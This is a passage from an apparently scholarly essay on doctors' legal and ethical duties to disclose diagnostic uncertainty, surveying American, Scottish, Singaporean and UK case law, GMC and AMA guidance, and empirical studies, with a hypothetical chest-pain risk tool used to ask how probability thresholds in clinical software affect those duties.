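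The court held that a doctor must inform the patient on discovering "an abnormality which may indicate risk or danger", even without a diagnosis. The patient needs to know about the abnormality, the risk and the tests that could confirm it or rule it out. Rauzi (1980), in *Informed Consent in Washington*, warned that lawyers were exploiting this doctrine by relabelling ordinary malpractice claims.

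The retreat began the next year with a case very like Anna's. *Keogan v. Holy Family Hospital* (Horowitz, 1980) describes Timothy Keogan, a 37-year-old with chest pain on mild exertion. His family doctor suspected angina but did not tell him, and diagnosed inflamed cartilage. The doctor also did not mention three available tests. The first was nitroglycerine under the tongue, which quickly relieves angina pain. The second was a treadmill electrocardiogram, which a witness thought was at least 80% effective in a case like Keogan's. The third was an X-ray of the coronary arteries with dye, which was highly accurate but killed two or three patients in a thousand. Keogan died of a heart attack within three weeks of his first visit.

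Horowitz thought the doctor should have told Keogan about the angina and the tests, but five justices disagreed. In a separate opinion in *Keogan v. Holy Family Hospital*, Justice Hicks argued that a suspicion was too little to create a duty, because otherwise anyone with chest pain would be owed "a short course in medicine". He counted 200 possible causes of chest pain, only three of them related to the heart. The objection is good in general but fits Keogan's case badly, because the doctor was already treating one particular cause. At the second visit he had prescribed a drug usually used for angina, but told Keogan only that it was for chest pain.

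*Backlund v. University of Washington* (1999) supplied the sentence that later courts quote. A newborn, Ashley Backlund, had jaundice, and her doctor treated it with light. He didn't tell her parents about a riskier alternative, replacing all her blood, and she suffered brain damage. The Washington Supreme Court allowed an informed-consent claim because the doctor had diagnosed the jaundice correctly and knew of the alternative. The parents lost on causation, since reasonable parents would still have chosen the light treatment. Along the way, the court remarked that a doctor who misdiagnoses a condition, and so does not know which treatments to offer, may be liable for negligence but not for failing to obtain informed consent. Its example was a doctor who takes a brain tumour for a passing headache. Siddoway points out that the court did not need this passage to decide the case. (The example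 has outgrown its origins: Hall lists *Backlund* as a case about a real tumour.)

In *Anaya Gomez*, Johnson turned the remark into a holding. He refused to overrule *Gates*, but called its facts unique and thought the court was unlikely to see such a case again. He distinguished it mainly because Gates's doctor had simple further tests available. The two cases are still closely similar, because Gates's doctor had also explained away an abnormal result, attributing the high pressure to Gates's tension during the test.

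Less than three months after *Anaya Gomez*, *Gates* helped another family in *Flyte v. Summit View Clinic* (Bjorgen, 2014). Kathryn Flyte was seven months pregnant when she visited a clinic during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Health authorities had advised clinics to give pregnant women with symptoms the antiviral drug Tamiflu, but the clinic told her about neither the pandemic nor the drug. She and her baby died. Her doctor testified that he had ruled out influenza, but he remembered nothing of the visit beyond what was in his notes. They listed a respiratory infection as his working diagnosis, chills and sweats of unknown origin, and an instruction to go to an emergency room if she got worse.

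The appeals court ordered a new trial because a jury could infer from the notes that the doctor had not ruled out influenza. A Washington doctor can therefore have a duty to discuss a disease that they have neither diagnosed nor ruled out. Hirsig had no such duty because nobody contradicted his testimony that he had ruled out the torn artery. Like Wisconsin's exemption, this rule gives a cautious doctor a reason to leave doubts out of the notes.

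### Where other states stand

According to Hall, most American courts treat a failure to recommend a test or treatment as a question of negligence, even in states with the patient standard. He cites a California case about a scan that would have revealed a brain abscess, and a New Jersey case about one that might have found bladder cancer. Ginsberg adds decisions from Colorado, Connecticut and West Virginia. Hall finds that when courts do enforce a duty to mention alternatives, the unmentioned option is nearly always less invasive than the one the doctor recommended. That pattern weakens Anna's complaint, which is that she should have been told about doing more.

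Alaska's Supreme Court has been more receptive. In *Marsingill v. O'Malley* (2006), a woman with stomach pain phoned her doctor, who told her to go to the emergency room. She asked what would happen there, said she felt better and stayed home. She had a blocked intestine, which left her with brain damage and paralysis. The court allowed an informed-consent claim even though the doctor had not been able to diagnose her. However, her complaint was that he had not explained how serious it might be to refuse his recommendation, whereas Anna never received a recommendation that she could refuse.

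Hall describes a draft of the American Law Institute's restatement of malpractice law that takes no position on whether informed-consent duties apply in full when a doctor recommends no treatment. The draft does require informed consent if the doctor goes on examining or testing the patient. Hall sees no difference in principle between recommending treatment and recommending none, since patients rely on a doctor's expertise when they go home as much as when they have surgery. In practice, though, the main risk of no treatment is that the patient needed some, so an informed-consent claim starts to look like a misdiagnosis claim. Work on the institute's *Restatement of the Law Third* ended in 2024, when members approved the draft. The US Supreme Court has since cited the restatement in *Chiles v. Salazar*, a case about conversion therapy, according to The ALI Adviser's *Torts*.

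The draft's duty to answer questions truthfully could have helped Gates, who had asked about her pressure test.

### What "ruled out" could mean for software

Hirsig ruled out a torn artery by weighing several signs together, without calculating the probability that he was wrong. A clinical AI model calculates a probability, and someone chooses the threshold below which the tool treats a disease as absent.

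Suppose the hospital raises the hypothetical chest-pain tool's threshold from 10% to 50%, so that the 400 patients with a 10% risk now fall below it. If "below the threshold" means "ruled out", the hospital has ended its doctors' duty to discuss heart attacks with those patients, even though nothing about the patients has changed.

The best argument that software is no different begins with doctors' own use of thresholds. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma because it is so rare at that age. Researchers could also quantify Hirsig's judgment by counting how many crash patients without his list of signs turn out to have torn arteries. A percentage on a screen doesn't measure Anna's own risk precisely, because equally good models can produce very different figures for the same patient. Models also almost never produce a probability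 of zero. If any remaining risk created a duty, almost no disease could be ruled out, and Anna would receive a list of 200 percentages, which would amount to Hicks's short course in medicine. To avoid that, someone would have to choose a second threshold, for disclosure.

On this view, negligence law can deal with a badly chosen threshold. In *Helling v. Carey*, the Washington Supreme Court held that reasonable care can require more than the profession's custom. But a separate opinion conceded that the doctors had taken all the usual precautions, and that holding them liable came close to strict liability. Few courts will impose such liability. If competent hospitals all use a 10% threshold, a heart attack patient whose estimated risk was below it will probably lose a misdiagnosis claim, and may have no other claim under *Davies*.

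The opposing argument is that software separates the probability of disease from the acceptable level of risk, which Hirsig judged together. The probability is an estimate about the patient, but the threshold is a decision about how many missed heart attacks to accept in order to avoid unnecessary tests, and patients may reasonably disagree with the hospital about that. The *Canterbury* judges adopted the patient standard to keep doctors from making such decisions alone, and with software, an administrator or a software company may be making them instead.

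A visible figure also weakens the main justification for Washington's rule, because a doctor who can see "2%" knows about the risk. The computer's record of that figure would be harder to explain away than the notes in *Flyte*. *Davies* protects a doctor who has ruled a condition out "entirely", which is a poor description of a 2% chance.

The second argument is the better one, but it does not justify disclosing every percentage. Johnson offered a more workable test in *Anaya Gomez*, under which disclosure depends on whether the process of diagnosis gives the patient an informed decision to make. A 2% risk of a heart attack passes if a blood test could reduce the doubt within hours, but a tiny risk of a disease that nobody can test for or treat does not. Gates had a borderline test result, a grave disease and a cheap way to find out more. Johnson doubted that the court would see such a case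 again, but a tool that scores every patient with chest pain could produce one every day.

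## Scotland and Singapore: two courts on whether a patient must hear the alternatives

A Scottish court has heard a claim very like Anna's, and the family that brought it lost. On the morning of 26 March 2009, a friend of Linda Taylor phoned a surgery in Ayrshire to say that Taylor had pain in her chest and left arm. Taylor was 32, smoked and weighed about 104 kg, according to Scottish Legal News' *Family of fatal heart attack victim fail in negligence claim*. Dr Thomas Malloch visited her at home, diagnosed muscular pain and an upset stomach, and prescribed pain relief. His differential diagnosis also included acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart that can mean a heart attack, but he did not mention it. Taylor died within an hour of his leaving.

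Her husband and three children sued the practice in *Taylor v Dailly Health Centre*. The experts disagreed about the diagnosis, according to *Medical negligence*, a note on the case by the law firm Anderson Strathern. The family's expert thought that the arm pain, together with Taylor's smoking, weight and family history, meant she had to be referred to hospital. He also relied on her husband's evidence that she had been breathless. The practice's expert said that she lacked the usual cardiac signs, such as an abnormal pulse, sweating or dizziness, and did not need immediate admission. Lord Tyre, who decided the case in 2018, preferred the practice's expert. Scottish Legal News quotes his conclusion that the diagnosis "was wrong, but it was not negligent".

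The family also brought an informed-consent claim. They argued that Malloch should have told Taylor that her symptoms could mean a heart problem and that she would have to go to hospital by ambulance to rule it out, so that she could weigh the risk herself. They relied on General Medical Council guidance and on *Montgomery*, which the Supreme Court had decided three years earlier.

### Why *Montgomery* did not help the Taylors

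Mrs Montgomery was small, diabetic and pregnant with a large baby. The chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth was 9% to 10%. Her doctor did not usually discuss this risk, because stuck shoulders rarely led to grave harm and because most women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was "not in the maternal interests". The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. The Scottish courts rejected the claim, but the Supreme Court allowed it, applying the patient standard both to the risk of a vaginal birth and to the alternative of a caesarean. The doctor's own evidence weakened the defence, because it showed that the information would probably have changed Mrs Montgomery's decision.

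The judges in *Montgomery* said that considering which investigations or treatments are possible is a matter of professional skill, but that discussing the recommended treatment and its alternatives with the patient is not entirely a matter of skill, because the patient is entitled to decide which risks to run. According to Liddell and colleagues, Lord Tyre treated the decision not to send Taylor to hospital as a matter of skill rather than a choice between treatments with different risks. He thought that applying *Montgomery* to it would extend that ruling significantly.

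The wording of *Montgomery* gives him some support, because it lists "investigatory" options among the matters of skill. But the judges added that doctors' expertise on the risks of an operation doesn't mean they alone decide whether to discuss those risks. By the same reasoning, whether to tell Taylor about a possible heart attack was not purely a medical question, even though it took medical knowledge to judge whether one could explain her pain. Staying at home and going to hospital also carried very different risks, a point Justice Roggensack left out of her dissent in *Jandre*.

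The Taylors would have struggled to prove causation even under the patient standard. They argued that Taylor would have gone to hospital and survived, but she had less than an hour to call an ambulance, get there and receive treatment.

### Two bright spots on a pancreas

A year earlier, in *Hii Chii Kok v Ooi Peng Jin London Lucien and another* (2017), the Singapore Court of Appeal had taken a broader view of what patients should hear. Hii, a Malaysian businessman with a law degree, had a tumour in his lung. In July 2010, a scan using a radioactive tracer to find such tumours showed two spots on his pancreas, but an MRI scan showed nothing there. The spots could be tumours of a kind prone to spread, or hyperplasia, a build-up of normal cells. Doctors could tell which only by examining the tissue after surgery.

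A panel of specialists at Singapore's National Cancer Centre discussed the case on 29 July, and one of them emailed Hii the same morning. The panel thought the spots were real but was unsure about the one in the head of the pancreas, where surgery would be more dangerous. It favoured removing the other spot. Hii could also wait six months for another scan, but a tumour might spread in the meantime. His surgeon, Dr Ooi, added by email that it would be "difficult for anyone to be conclusive". About fifteen minutes later, Hii chose to have both spots removed, knowing that the operation carried a 5% risk of death. The spots turned out to be hyperplasia. A month after the surgery he was vomiting blood, and he needed further operations.

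He sued for misdiagnosis and for poor advice. The court kept the professional standard for forming a diagnosis and for carrying out treatment, but replaced it for advice. Its reason was that a patient is mostly passive while doctors take blood and read scans. Once the doctor has a working diagnosis and recommends something, the patient has to make a decision. The court's new test for advice had three steps:

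- The patient identifies information that a reasonable person in the same position would have found material, or that the doctor knew was important to this patient.
- The court checks whether the doctor had that information. If not, the complaint is really about diagnosis or treatment, and the professional standard applies.
- If the doctor had the information and withheld it, the doctor has to justify doing so, for example because the patient had chosen not to hear it.

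The court then said that when a diagnosis is uncertain, material information may include how certain the doctor is, why the doctor is not more certain, and whether anything more can be done to resolve the doubt. It will generally also include the possibility of a differential diagnosis and the reasons for it.

Hii's doctors won because they had told him all this. One had written to him about "a significant amount of uncertainty", and Hii had replied that he agreed. When he asked about an ultrasound through the gut wall, Ooi explained that a positive result would help but a negative one would not make it safe to leave the spot alone. Another doctor suggested a biopsy and a second opinion, but Hii pursued neither. The misdiagnosis claim failed because several specialists had reached the same view and leading experts supported it. The court noted that Hii would have lost under either standard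 of disclosure, so its remarks on uncertainty did not decide the case, but it made them deliberately to settle the law.

Hii also listed fourteen things he said nobody had told him. One was that the centre had used the scan on only twenty patients, and only five times to diagnose pancreatic tumours. The court held that a reasonable patient would need to know the scan's limitations, in particular that it could produce false positives, but would not need those numbers. This is the closest any of these cases comes to a ruling on what patients should hear about a diagnostic machine. Applied to software, the ruling suggests that Anna needs to know that the tool can miss a heart attack, but not how many patients were in the training data. A bare percentage may not be enough either. The court cited the Canadian position that doctors must not only relay probabilities but also make sure the patient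 understands what would happen if the risk came about.

Taylor's family would have had a better chance under this test. Malloch had a working diagnosis and was recommending that she stay at home with painkillers, so he was already at the stage of giving advice. A reasonable patient would want to hear about a possible heart attack, and Malloch had considered one. He would have needed a good reason for not mentioning it.

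However, a doctor who had never considered that the patient might have a heart problem would have had nothing to disclose. Her family could then have claimed only for misdiagnosis, which is judged by the more lenient professional standard. A hospital could create the same gap by setting its software to hide low probabilities from doctors.

### What Singapore's parliament changed

The court's test for advice lasted five years, until a new section 37 of the Civil Law Act took effect on 1 July 2022. The Parliament of Singapore's *Civil Law (Amendment) Bill* (2020) introduced the section. The law firm Kennedys' guide, *A healthcare professional's duty to advise*, describes the section as an attempt to balance the doctor-centred and patient-centred approaches.

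Under section 37, a doctor meets the standard if a respectable body of medical opinion accepts the advice as reasonable practice. But that opinion protects the doctor only if it requires doctors to give patients the information that someone in their circumstances would reasonably need to make an informed decision, along with anything the doctor knows, or should know, is material to the particular patient. Doctors' testimony about accepted practice therefore matters again, but they cannot justify a colleague's failure to disclose such information simply by saying they would have withheld it too.

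Tin and Cheng note in *Medicine and the Law* that the section deals only with advice and leaves the law on diagnosis and treatment unchanged. The boundary between diagnosis and advice therefore still matters, and a possible heart attack that a doctor has considered but not mentioned is a borderline case. The court's list of what an uncertain patient needs to hear remains a sensible guide to what a patient would "reasonably need", but doctors cannot yet rely on it. Tan and Gunasekaran report in *Understanding Section 37's Impact on the Duty to Advise* that significant uncertainty about the section remained two years after it took effect.

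### The drug Neil McCulloch did not hear about

Lord Tyre was also the first judge to hear *McCulloch*, the case in which the UK Supreme Court later decided when each of the two standards applies. Neil McCulloch, aged 39, went into hospital in March 2012 with chest pain, nausea and vomiting. A cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, thought that his symptoms did not fit a standard diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. McCulloch improved and went home on antibiotics, but was back within days with more pain. When Labinjoh saw him on 3 April, he said he had no chest pain. She neither prescribed nor mentioned anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. He went home on 6 April and died of a cardiac arrest the next day. The recorded cause was pericarditis with a build-up of fluid around the heart.

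Some doctors would have prescribed the drugs, but a responsible body of opinion supported Labinjoh's decision not to. The family argued that a judge should decide which alternatives are reasonable enough to mention. The court unanimously held that the professional standard applies to that question. The patient standard then governs what the doctor says about the treatments that are reasonable under the professional standard. The doctor must explain their advantages, disadvantages and material risks, and must also mention doing nothing if that is a reasonable option.

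The judges thought this followed from *Montgomery* and from medical guidance. They also gave practical reasons. A doctor should not have to present a treatment that he or she considers clinically inappropriate, and too many options could overwhelm patients. Doctors also need to know in advance what the law expects of them, and they could not know this if a judge decided afterwards which treatments had been reasonable.

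The family's lawyers pointed out that calling a treatment "unsuitable" involves a value judgement that a patient may disagree with, and that how much a patient hears would now depend on which doctor was on duty. A patient who wanted the treatment could ask another doctor for it. The family's rule would not have required a long list in this case, because the dispute was about one familiar type of drug that other competent doctors would have prescribed. Labinjoh could have mentioned it and explained why she advised against it. The need for predictability is harder to answer, since Wisconsin's doctors had made the same complaint about *Jandre*.

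Labinjoh did not consider the drugs partly because there was no clear diagnosis of pericarditis. Her uncertainty therefore reduced what she had to tell McCulloch, whereas in *Hii Chii Kok* uncertainty increased what the doctors had to disclose. The difference arises because the Supreme Court, in its worked example, started with a diagnosis and narrowed down the treatments for it. It did not consider a patient who might have a different disease.

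### The argument for the patient standard

Liddell and colleagues argue that the patient standard should apply to what doctors say about a diagnosis. They wrote before the Supreme Court decided *McCulloch*, when *Taylor* was the only British case to have addressed the point. They argue, partly on grounds of autonomy, that if patients are entitled to hear about alternative treatments, they should also hear about the alternative diagnoses that would call for those treatments. They quote the legal scholars José Miola and Rob Heywood, who argue that a possible alternative diagnosis is plainly relevant to a patient's choice.

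*McCulloch* weakens this step, because patients are now entitled to hear only about alternatives that are reasonable by professional standards. Responsible doctors had testified that Taylor did not need to go to hospital, so a court today could hold that hospital was not a reasonable alternative and end its inquiry there.

*McCulloch* does not affect the other part of the argument, which is about preventing harm. Liddell and colleagues think disclosure matters most when one of the possible diseases is serious, or when knowing about it would help the patient respond if the symptoms change. Taylor's case met both conditions. Even if Malloch was right not to send her to hospital, she or her family might have called an ambulance sooner if they had known what he was worried about.

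The Supreme Court's reasons also fit diagnoses less well than treatments. A doctor who describes a treatment may seem to be offering it, while one who says "this is probably a muscle, but it could be your heart" is only reporting a belief. A court could therefore adapt the *McCulloch* split by letting the profession decide which diseases are realistic possibilities and using the patient standard to decide which of those to mention. Malloch, for example, had already listed a heart problem as a possible diagnosis.

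Liddell and colleagues accept that disclosure could overload patients, take up time on conversations that many could not follow, and encourage needless tests. They reply that critics made the same predictions about *Montgomery* and have not produced data to support them. That answers critics who are confident of these harms, but it doesn't show that the harms are small. The Singapore judges worried little about defensive medicine because their rule concerned what doctors say rather than which tests they order. But Justice Prosser's doubt in *Jandre* applies here too, because Malloch would have found it hard to leave Taylor at home with painkillers after telling her that it might be her heart. The rule would probably lead to some extra hospital visits. These seem justified for a disease that can kill within the hour and that a hospital can test for, but the argument is much weaker for the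 other 200 or so causes of chest pain.

### When everyone misses the same thing

*DS against NHS Grampian* (2025), a more recent ruling by Scotland's Sheriff Appeal Court, concerns a specialist who missed a cyst on a patient's brain scan in 2013 and reported nothing abnormal. Two years later, doctors in Poland found the cyst, which was 17 mm across. The trial judge found the specialist negligent and awarded £7,500.

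The appeal court reversed the trial judge's decision. The health board's expert had testified that readers miss about 5% of such abnormalities, and more when the finding is unexpected. He had also informally asked experienced colleagues, about a quarter of whom would not have reported the cyst. The appeal judges held that the trial judge could not simply prefer the patient's expert, who had himself called such cysts "a common miss". The patient also cited *Montgomery*, and the board answered with *McCulloch*, arguing that British doctors would not have recommended surgery anyway. The court decided negligence on the missed cyst alone.

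Under the professional standard, a known error rate can help defend a doctor who makes the error. The specialist could not have told the patient about a cyst she had not noticed, but somebody could have told the patient that a scan can look clear and still miss something. Likewise, if every competent chest-pain tool misses 10% of heart attacks, that figure could become part of the defence when one misses Anna's, even though nobody told her about it.

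### The receptionist's estimate

Many patients get their first information from someone who is not a clinician. In 2010, Michael Darnley went to an emergency department in Croydon, south London, after being hit on the head in an assault. The receptionist told him he would have to wait up to four or five hours, though a triage nurse would have seen him within about thirty minutes. He left after nineteen minutes, collapsed at home from bleeding inside the skull, and has permanent brain damage.

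In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), the Supreme Court held the hospital trust liable. The trust had a duty to take reasonable care not to give patients misleading information that could foreseeably lead to injury, and this duty applied even though a receptionist, not a clinician, had given the information. Liddell and colleagues note that the court compared the receptionist with an averagely competent and well-informed person doing the same job, rather than using the Bolam test. Darnley's decision to leave did not defeat his claim, because it was predictable that a patient expecting a five-hour wait would go home.

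A hospital that puts a symptom checker at its front desk would have difficulty arguing that *Darnley* does not apply. If the program's output wrongly indicated to Anna that she could safely go home, the hospital could not escape responsibility merely because the advice did not come from a doctor. It is less clear what standard of care would replace that of the averagely competent receptionist. The duty in *Darnley* is narrower than the one in *Hii Chii Kok*, because it forbids misleading patients but does not require anyone to volunteer doubts. "You do not have a heart problem" would mislead a patient with a 2% risk, but "See your doctor if the pain continues" might not, even if the program had calculated the 2% and did not display it.

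## The General Medical Council's rule on admitting doubt, and what experiments show

*Darnley* only forbids hospitals to mislead patients, but British doctors also have a professional duty to volunteer their doubts. Under *Good medical practice*, the GMC's core professional standards, they "must" give patients the information they want or need, including "any uncertainties about diagnosis and prognosis". The GMC's more detailed guidance on consent adds that patients will usually need to hear about options for further investigation, which Dr Bullis left out when she sent Thomas Jandre home.

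The consent guidance uses a softer verb, "should", in its sentence about explaining an uncertain diagnosis. The GMC uses "must" for duties that doctors have to meet unless they can justify not doing so, and "should" for duties that may not fit the situation or that circumstances beyond the doctor's control may prevent. Under "should", a full waiting room would give Anna's doctor a better excuse for not explaining the uncertainty.

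Sparing Anna a bad night would not be an excuse under either. The consent guidance lets a doctor withhold needed information only in "very exceptional circumstances", when sharing it would cause serious harm. Being upset or refusing treatment does not count as serious harm. A doctor who postpones the conversation should tell the patient there is more to discuss, and must record what was left out and why.

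The GMC does not explain how to tell a patient about doubt, as Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2023) point out in *Creating and administering video vignettes*. It also doesn't specify how much doubt a doctor must have before the duty applies. Few diagnoses are certain, so taken literally, the duty would apply at almost every appointment. Elsewhere in the guidance, the GMC accepts that doctors cannot reasonably list every possible harm, but expects them usually to mention any risk of serious harm, "however unlikely it is to occur". That passage concerns the patient's options, including taking no action. Going home with painkillers is close to taking no action, so on this reading Anna's doctor should have mentioned her heart. If the guidance is read more narrowly, "it's probably muscular" might be enough, because "probably" admits some doubt.

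The GMC also enforces its standards loosely. It does not treat every departure from them as serious, and it considers whether the behaviour was persistent and what pressures the doctor was under. Since December 2024 its register has included physician associates and anaesthesia associates as well as doctors. Its rules bind only the people on that register, so they do not apply to a company that sells a symptom checker.

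### Two American comparisons

The American Medical Association (AMA) has no equally direct rule. Under *2.1.1 Informed Consent* (2024), part of the AMA's ethics code, doctors should tell patients the diagnosis "(when known)" and the risks and benefits of every option, including forgoing treatment. The code gives no guidance on what to tell patients when the diagnosis is unknown. It also describes informed consent as a conversation that ends with the patient authorising a specific intervention, but Anna did not authorise any intervention by going home.

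The AMA's separate opinion *2.1.3 Withholding Information from Patients* (2022) fills part of the gap. It calls withholding pertinent medical information without the patient's knowledge or consent "ethically unacceptable", except in an emergency when the patient cannot make decisions. A possible heart attack is surely pertinent, so an American doctor who reads the two opinions together can arrive at something like the GMC's rule. The AMA is stricter than the GMC on withholding because it makes no exception for serious harm, although a doctor may spread difficult information over several conversations.

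The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), an influential American report, defines diagnostic error as failing to establish an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem, or failing to communicate that explanation to the patient. This definition doesn't clearly cover a doctor who hides doubt. If Anna has only strained a muscle, her doctor found the right explanation and told her, so there was no error. If she is having a heart attack, the doctor's explanation was wrong, which is already an error. In both cases, hiding the doubt is not an error in itself unless an "explanation" has to include how sure the doctor is.

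### Thirty-six doctors and four cases

Doctors with the same information, working under the same guidance, tell patients very different things. For *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty* (2024), Cox, Hatfield and Fritz recruited 36 doctors from five British hospitals and gave each the same four written cases. The doctors told an interviewer exactly what they would say to a typical patient. They knew the study was about differences in communication, but not that it was about uncertainty.

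One case was a 45-year-old man with chest pain that began during mild exertion. His tests were normal and he was about to go home. A heart attack was essentially ruled out, but there was a small chance that this was his first episode of angina. The other cases involved long-standing bowel trouble, mild anaemia and a sudden severe headache.

| Case | What the doctor told the patient | Share of doctors |
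|---|---|---|
| Bowel trouble | Named only irritable bowel syndrome | 47% |
| Anaemia | Named a possible benign cause | 83% |
| Anaemia | Mentioned cancer | 42% |
| Chest pain | Admitted that the cause was unknown | 36% |
| Headache | Admitted that the cause was unknown | 25% |
| Headache | Mentioned how well the scan detects a bleed | 39% |

Half of the doctors presented irritable bowel syndrome as a definite diagnosis, though no test can confirm it, and only one said outright that it might be wrong. The sample is small and the doctors were not seeing a real patient, so the percentages are rough. Still, the variation is striking because the patient's circumstances could not explain it.

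The doctors often shared the aims of not alarming patients and keeping their trust, but disagreed about how to achieve them. Most thought that mentioning an unlikely cancer would frighten people. A few thought it would calm them, because patients already worried about cancer go home wondering whether the doctor considered it. Some would explain more to an anxious patient and others less. One doctor saw no point in sending a patient home and then saying that the scan might have been a false negative, while another thought patients would lose confidence if a disease turned up later that nobody had mentioned. Most of the doctors had received no formal teaching on the subject.

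Doctors also rarely discuss uncertainty in recordings of real appointments. *Safety netting advice for respiratory tract infections in out-of-hours primary care* analyses videos of 77 consultations and reports no discussion of uncertainty in most of them. Doctors gave proper safety-netting advice in 26, limited advice in 33 and none in 18. They gave proper advice to 10 of the 14 patients who received an immediate or delayed antibiotic prescription, but to only 16 of the 63 who received neither. Patients who leave without treatment, as Anna nearly did, may therefore also leave with less advice about what to watch for.

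### What patients made of it

The same Cambridge group then studied the public's views in *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?* (Cox, Hatfield and colleagues, 2025). They showed 111 adults two videos of a doctor speaking to the camera about either a headache or a change in bowel habit. The doctor discussed the uncertainty in one video and acknowledged none in the other. The researchers randomised which symptom each person heard about and the order of the videos.

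Seventy-one people (64%, 95% confidence interval 55% to 73%) preferred the version with more uncertainty, and 40 preferred the other. The more uncertain version also worried people more, by 1.14 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Trust in the doctor rose by 0.17 points and perceived competence by 0.35, but both changes were too small to distinguish from no effect. Some participants said that the more uncertain version was scarier but that they still wanted it.

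Neither education nor scores on a questionnaire about tolerating uncertainty predicted which video people preferred. This undermines the common idea that a good doctor can sense how much a patient wants to hear. Asking the patient helps only partly, because someone who does not know that a brain scan can miss a bleed will not think to ask about it. Cox and colleagues conclude that doctors should lean towards disclosure unless a patient has made clear that they don't want it, arguing that this suits the majority. A better argument is that patients can tell a doctor who is saying too much to stop, but usually don't know when something has been left out.

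Several features of the study weaken this result somewhat. The uncertain scripts were longer and included more of the doctor's reasoning, so participants may have liked the explanation rather than the doubt. Unlike real patients, they also saw both versions, so those who watched the confident doctor second already knew what that doctor was leaving out. About three-quarters of them had a degree, and the design did not require any of them to have the condition in the video.

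By contrast, Cox and colleagues report that an earlier experiment in paediatrics (Bhise, Meyer, Menon and others, 2018) linked explicit statements of diagnostic uncertainty to lower ratings of the doctor's competence and to less trust and confidence. The two findings may be compatible. The Cambridge videos mixed open admissions of uncertainty with softer words such as "likely", and also explained what the tests had excluded. A doctor who says only "I don't know what this is" gives the listener much less information, and a parent may find that statement harder to accept about a child.

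Older evidence also suggests that how doctors admit uncertainty matters. Cox and colleagues' 2021 review describes a British survey in which family doctors and patients rated fourteen ways of showing uncertainty. Both groups thought remarks like "Let's see what happens" would damage patients' confidence most, and patients expected more damage than doctors did. Neither group minded a doctor consulting a book or a computer, and some thought it would help. This finding is mildly encouraging for a doctor who checks Anna's risk on a screen, but the survey asked people to imagine their reactions, and looking something up is not the same as reading out a 2% risk of a heart attack.

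The review also covers a small study of QCancer, a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. The 19 members of the public and 17 practitioners who took part wanted doctors to share the result openly even if it increased worry, and thought that hiding it could damage trust. All the members of the public had experience of cancer, either their own or a relative's or friend's, so they may have cared more about candour than most people.

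### Come back if it gets worse

Most of the 36 doctors told patients when to return, but few told them why. In the headache case, 77% gave return advice without mentioning that they might have missed something, and one doctor mentioned that possibility. In the bowel case, only one doctor explained that blood in the stool or weight loss could mean cancer.

Suppose Anna's doctor had warned her only about breathlessness and pain spreading to her arm. That night she feels sick and starts to sweat. Both can be signs of a heart attack, but the doctor mentioned neither, and she believes she has a strained muscle, so she blames the painkillers. If the doctor had also told her the reason for the warning, a concern about her heart, she could have recognised a symptom that the doctor forgot to mention.

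It also gives her permission to doubt the diagnosis. Interviews with 27 British patients whose cancer was found after an emergency visit, summarised in the 2021 review, suggest that fear of cancer and embarrassment about tests can make people cling to a benign diagnosis once they have one. A vague instruction to return "if it gets worse" does little to counter this. *Role of communicating diagnostic uncertainty in the safety-netting process* quotes a more useful explanation from a doctor in the Cambridge interviews, who said that the pain was unlikely to come from the heart but that nobody could be categorical, and added, "we don't want you putting symptoms down to indigestion in the future".

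This is a good argument with little evidence behind it. In the video experiment, the uncertain version raised people's stated likelihood of seeking further care by only 0.31 points out of 10, which could easily be chance. But most people said they would be very likely to return whichever version they saw, which left little room for improvement. It is also easier to say online that you would return than to give up a day's work to sit in an emergency department with what may be a pulled muscle. In *Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up*, Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues (2022) found that safety-netting varies widely and that doctors lack evidence-based guidance on how to word it.

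### A checklist for going home

More than a third of patients discharged from American emergency departments leave without a clear diagnosis. Thomas Jefferson University's *Uncertainty Communication Competence Instrument* (2019), better known as the Uncertainty Communication Checklist, supplies much of the detail that the GMC leaves out. It is a scoring sheet on which an actor playing the patient marks 21 items "yes" or "no".

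Some of the items are demanding, and Anna's doctor would have failed several of them. A doctor has to say clearly that there is no confirmed explanation for the symptoms, describe in lay terms at least one condition that was considered, and say whom to see next and when. "Return if you feel worse" scores a "no" because the doctor has to name specific symptoms or events.

But the checklist does not require doctors to explain the reason for the return advice. A doctor could score "yes" for warning Anna about breathlessness without connecting it to her heart. The item on possible diagnoses is also easy to satisfy. In one of its model answers, the doctor tells a patient with chest pain that acid reflux is the most likely cause. No item covers the limits of the tests. In one model answer, the doctor tells the patient that because an X-ray was normal, "we know that you do not have any lung infection",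 which is more than an X-ray can establish. Dr Bullis could have given Jandre that kind of answer about his normal CT scan.

Training doctors to use the checklist changes what they say, at least to actors. Rising, Cameron and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating Diagnostic Uncertainty at Emergency Department Discharge*, randomised 109 trainee doctors at two sites to take a course immediately or later. The course combined online lessons, a phone app, feedback and practice with actors by video. When the researchers tested everyone 16 to 19 weeks later, 52.7% of those who had taken the course reached the passing standard, compared with 3.7% of those still waiting. The trial scored doctors on the checklist the course had taught and did not measure whether patients benefited.

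Four years later, McCarthy, Hernandez and colleagues surveyed the same doctors for *Sustained Impact* (2025). Of the 65 who replied, 74% said they used the skills often or all the time, though doctors who had stopped using the skills were perhaps less likely to answer. Ninety percent of respondents rated it "very important" to tell patients that the team had not found any life-threatening or dangerous conditions, a higher share than for any other item. Hearing this is helpful after thorough tests, but it could do harm after a weak test, because patients may take "we have not found" to mean "you do not have".

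*Developing a Framework and Electronic Tool for Communicating Diagnostic Uncertainty* (Khazen, Mirica and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-page leaflet that tells patients what is uncertain about their diagnosis. A group in Boston designed it with help from doctors, patients and software experts. The leaflet covers the most likely diagnosis, the limits of the tests, the expected course of the illness and the plan for follow-up. The doctor dictates it in front of the patient, who can interrupt, and prints it at the end of the visit. Fifteen patients tried the leaflet and liked it, but the two doctors who used it had helped to design it, and the team was unsure whether less committed colleagues would use it.

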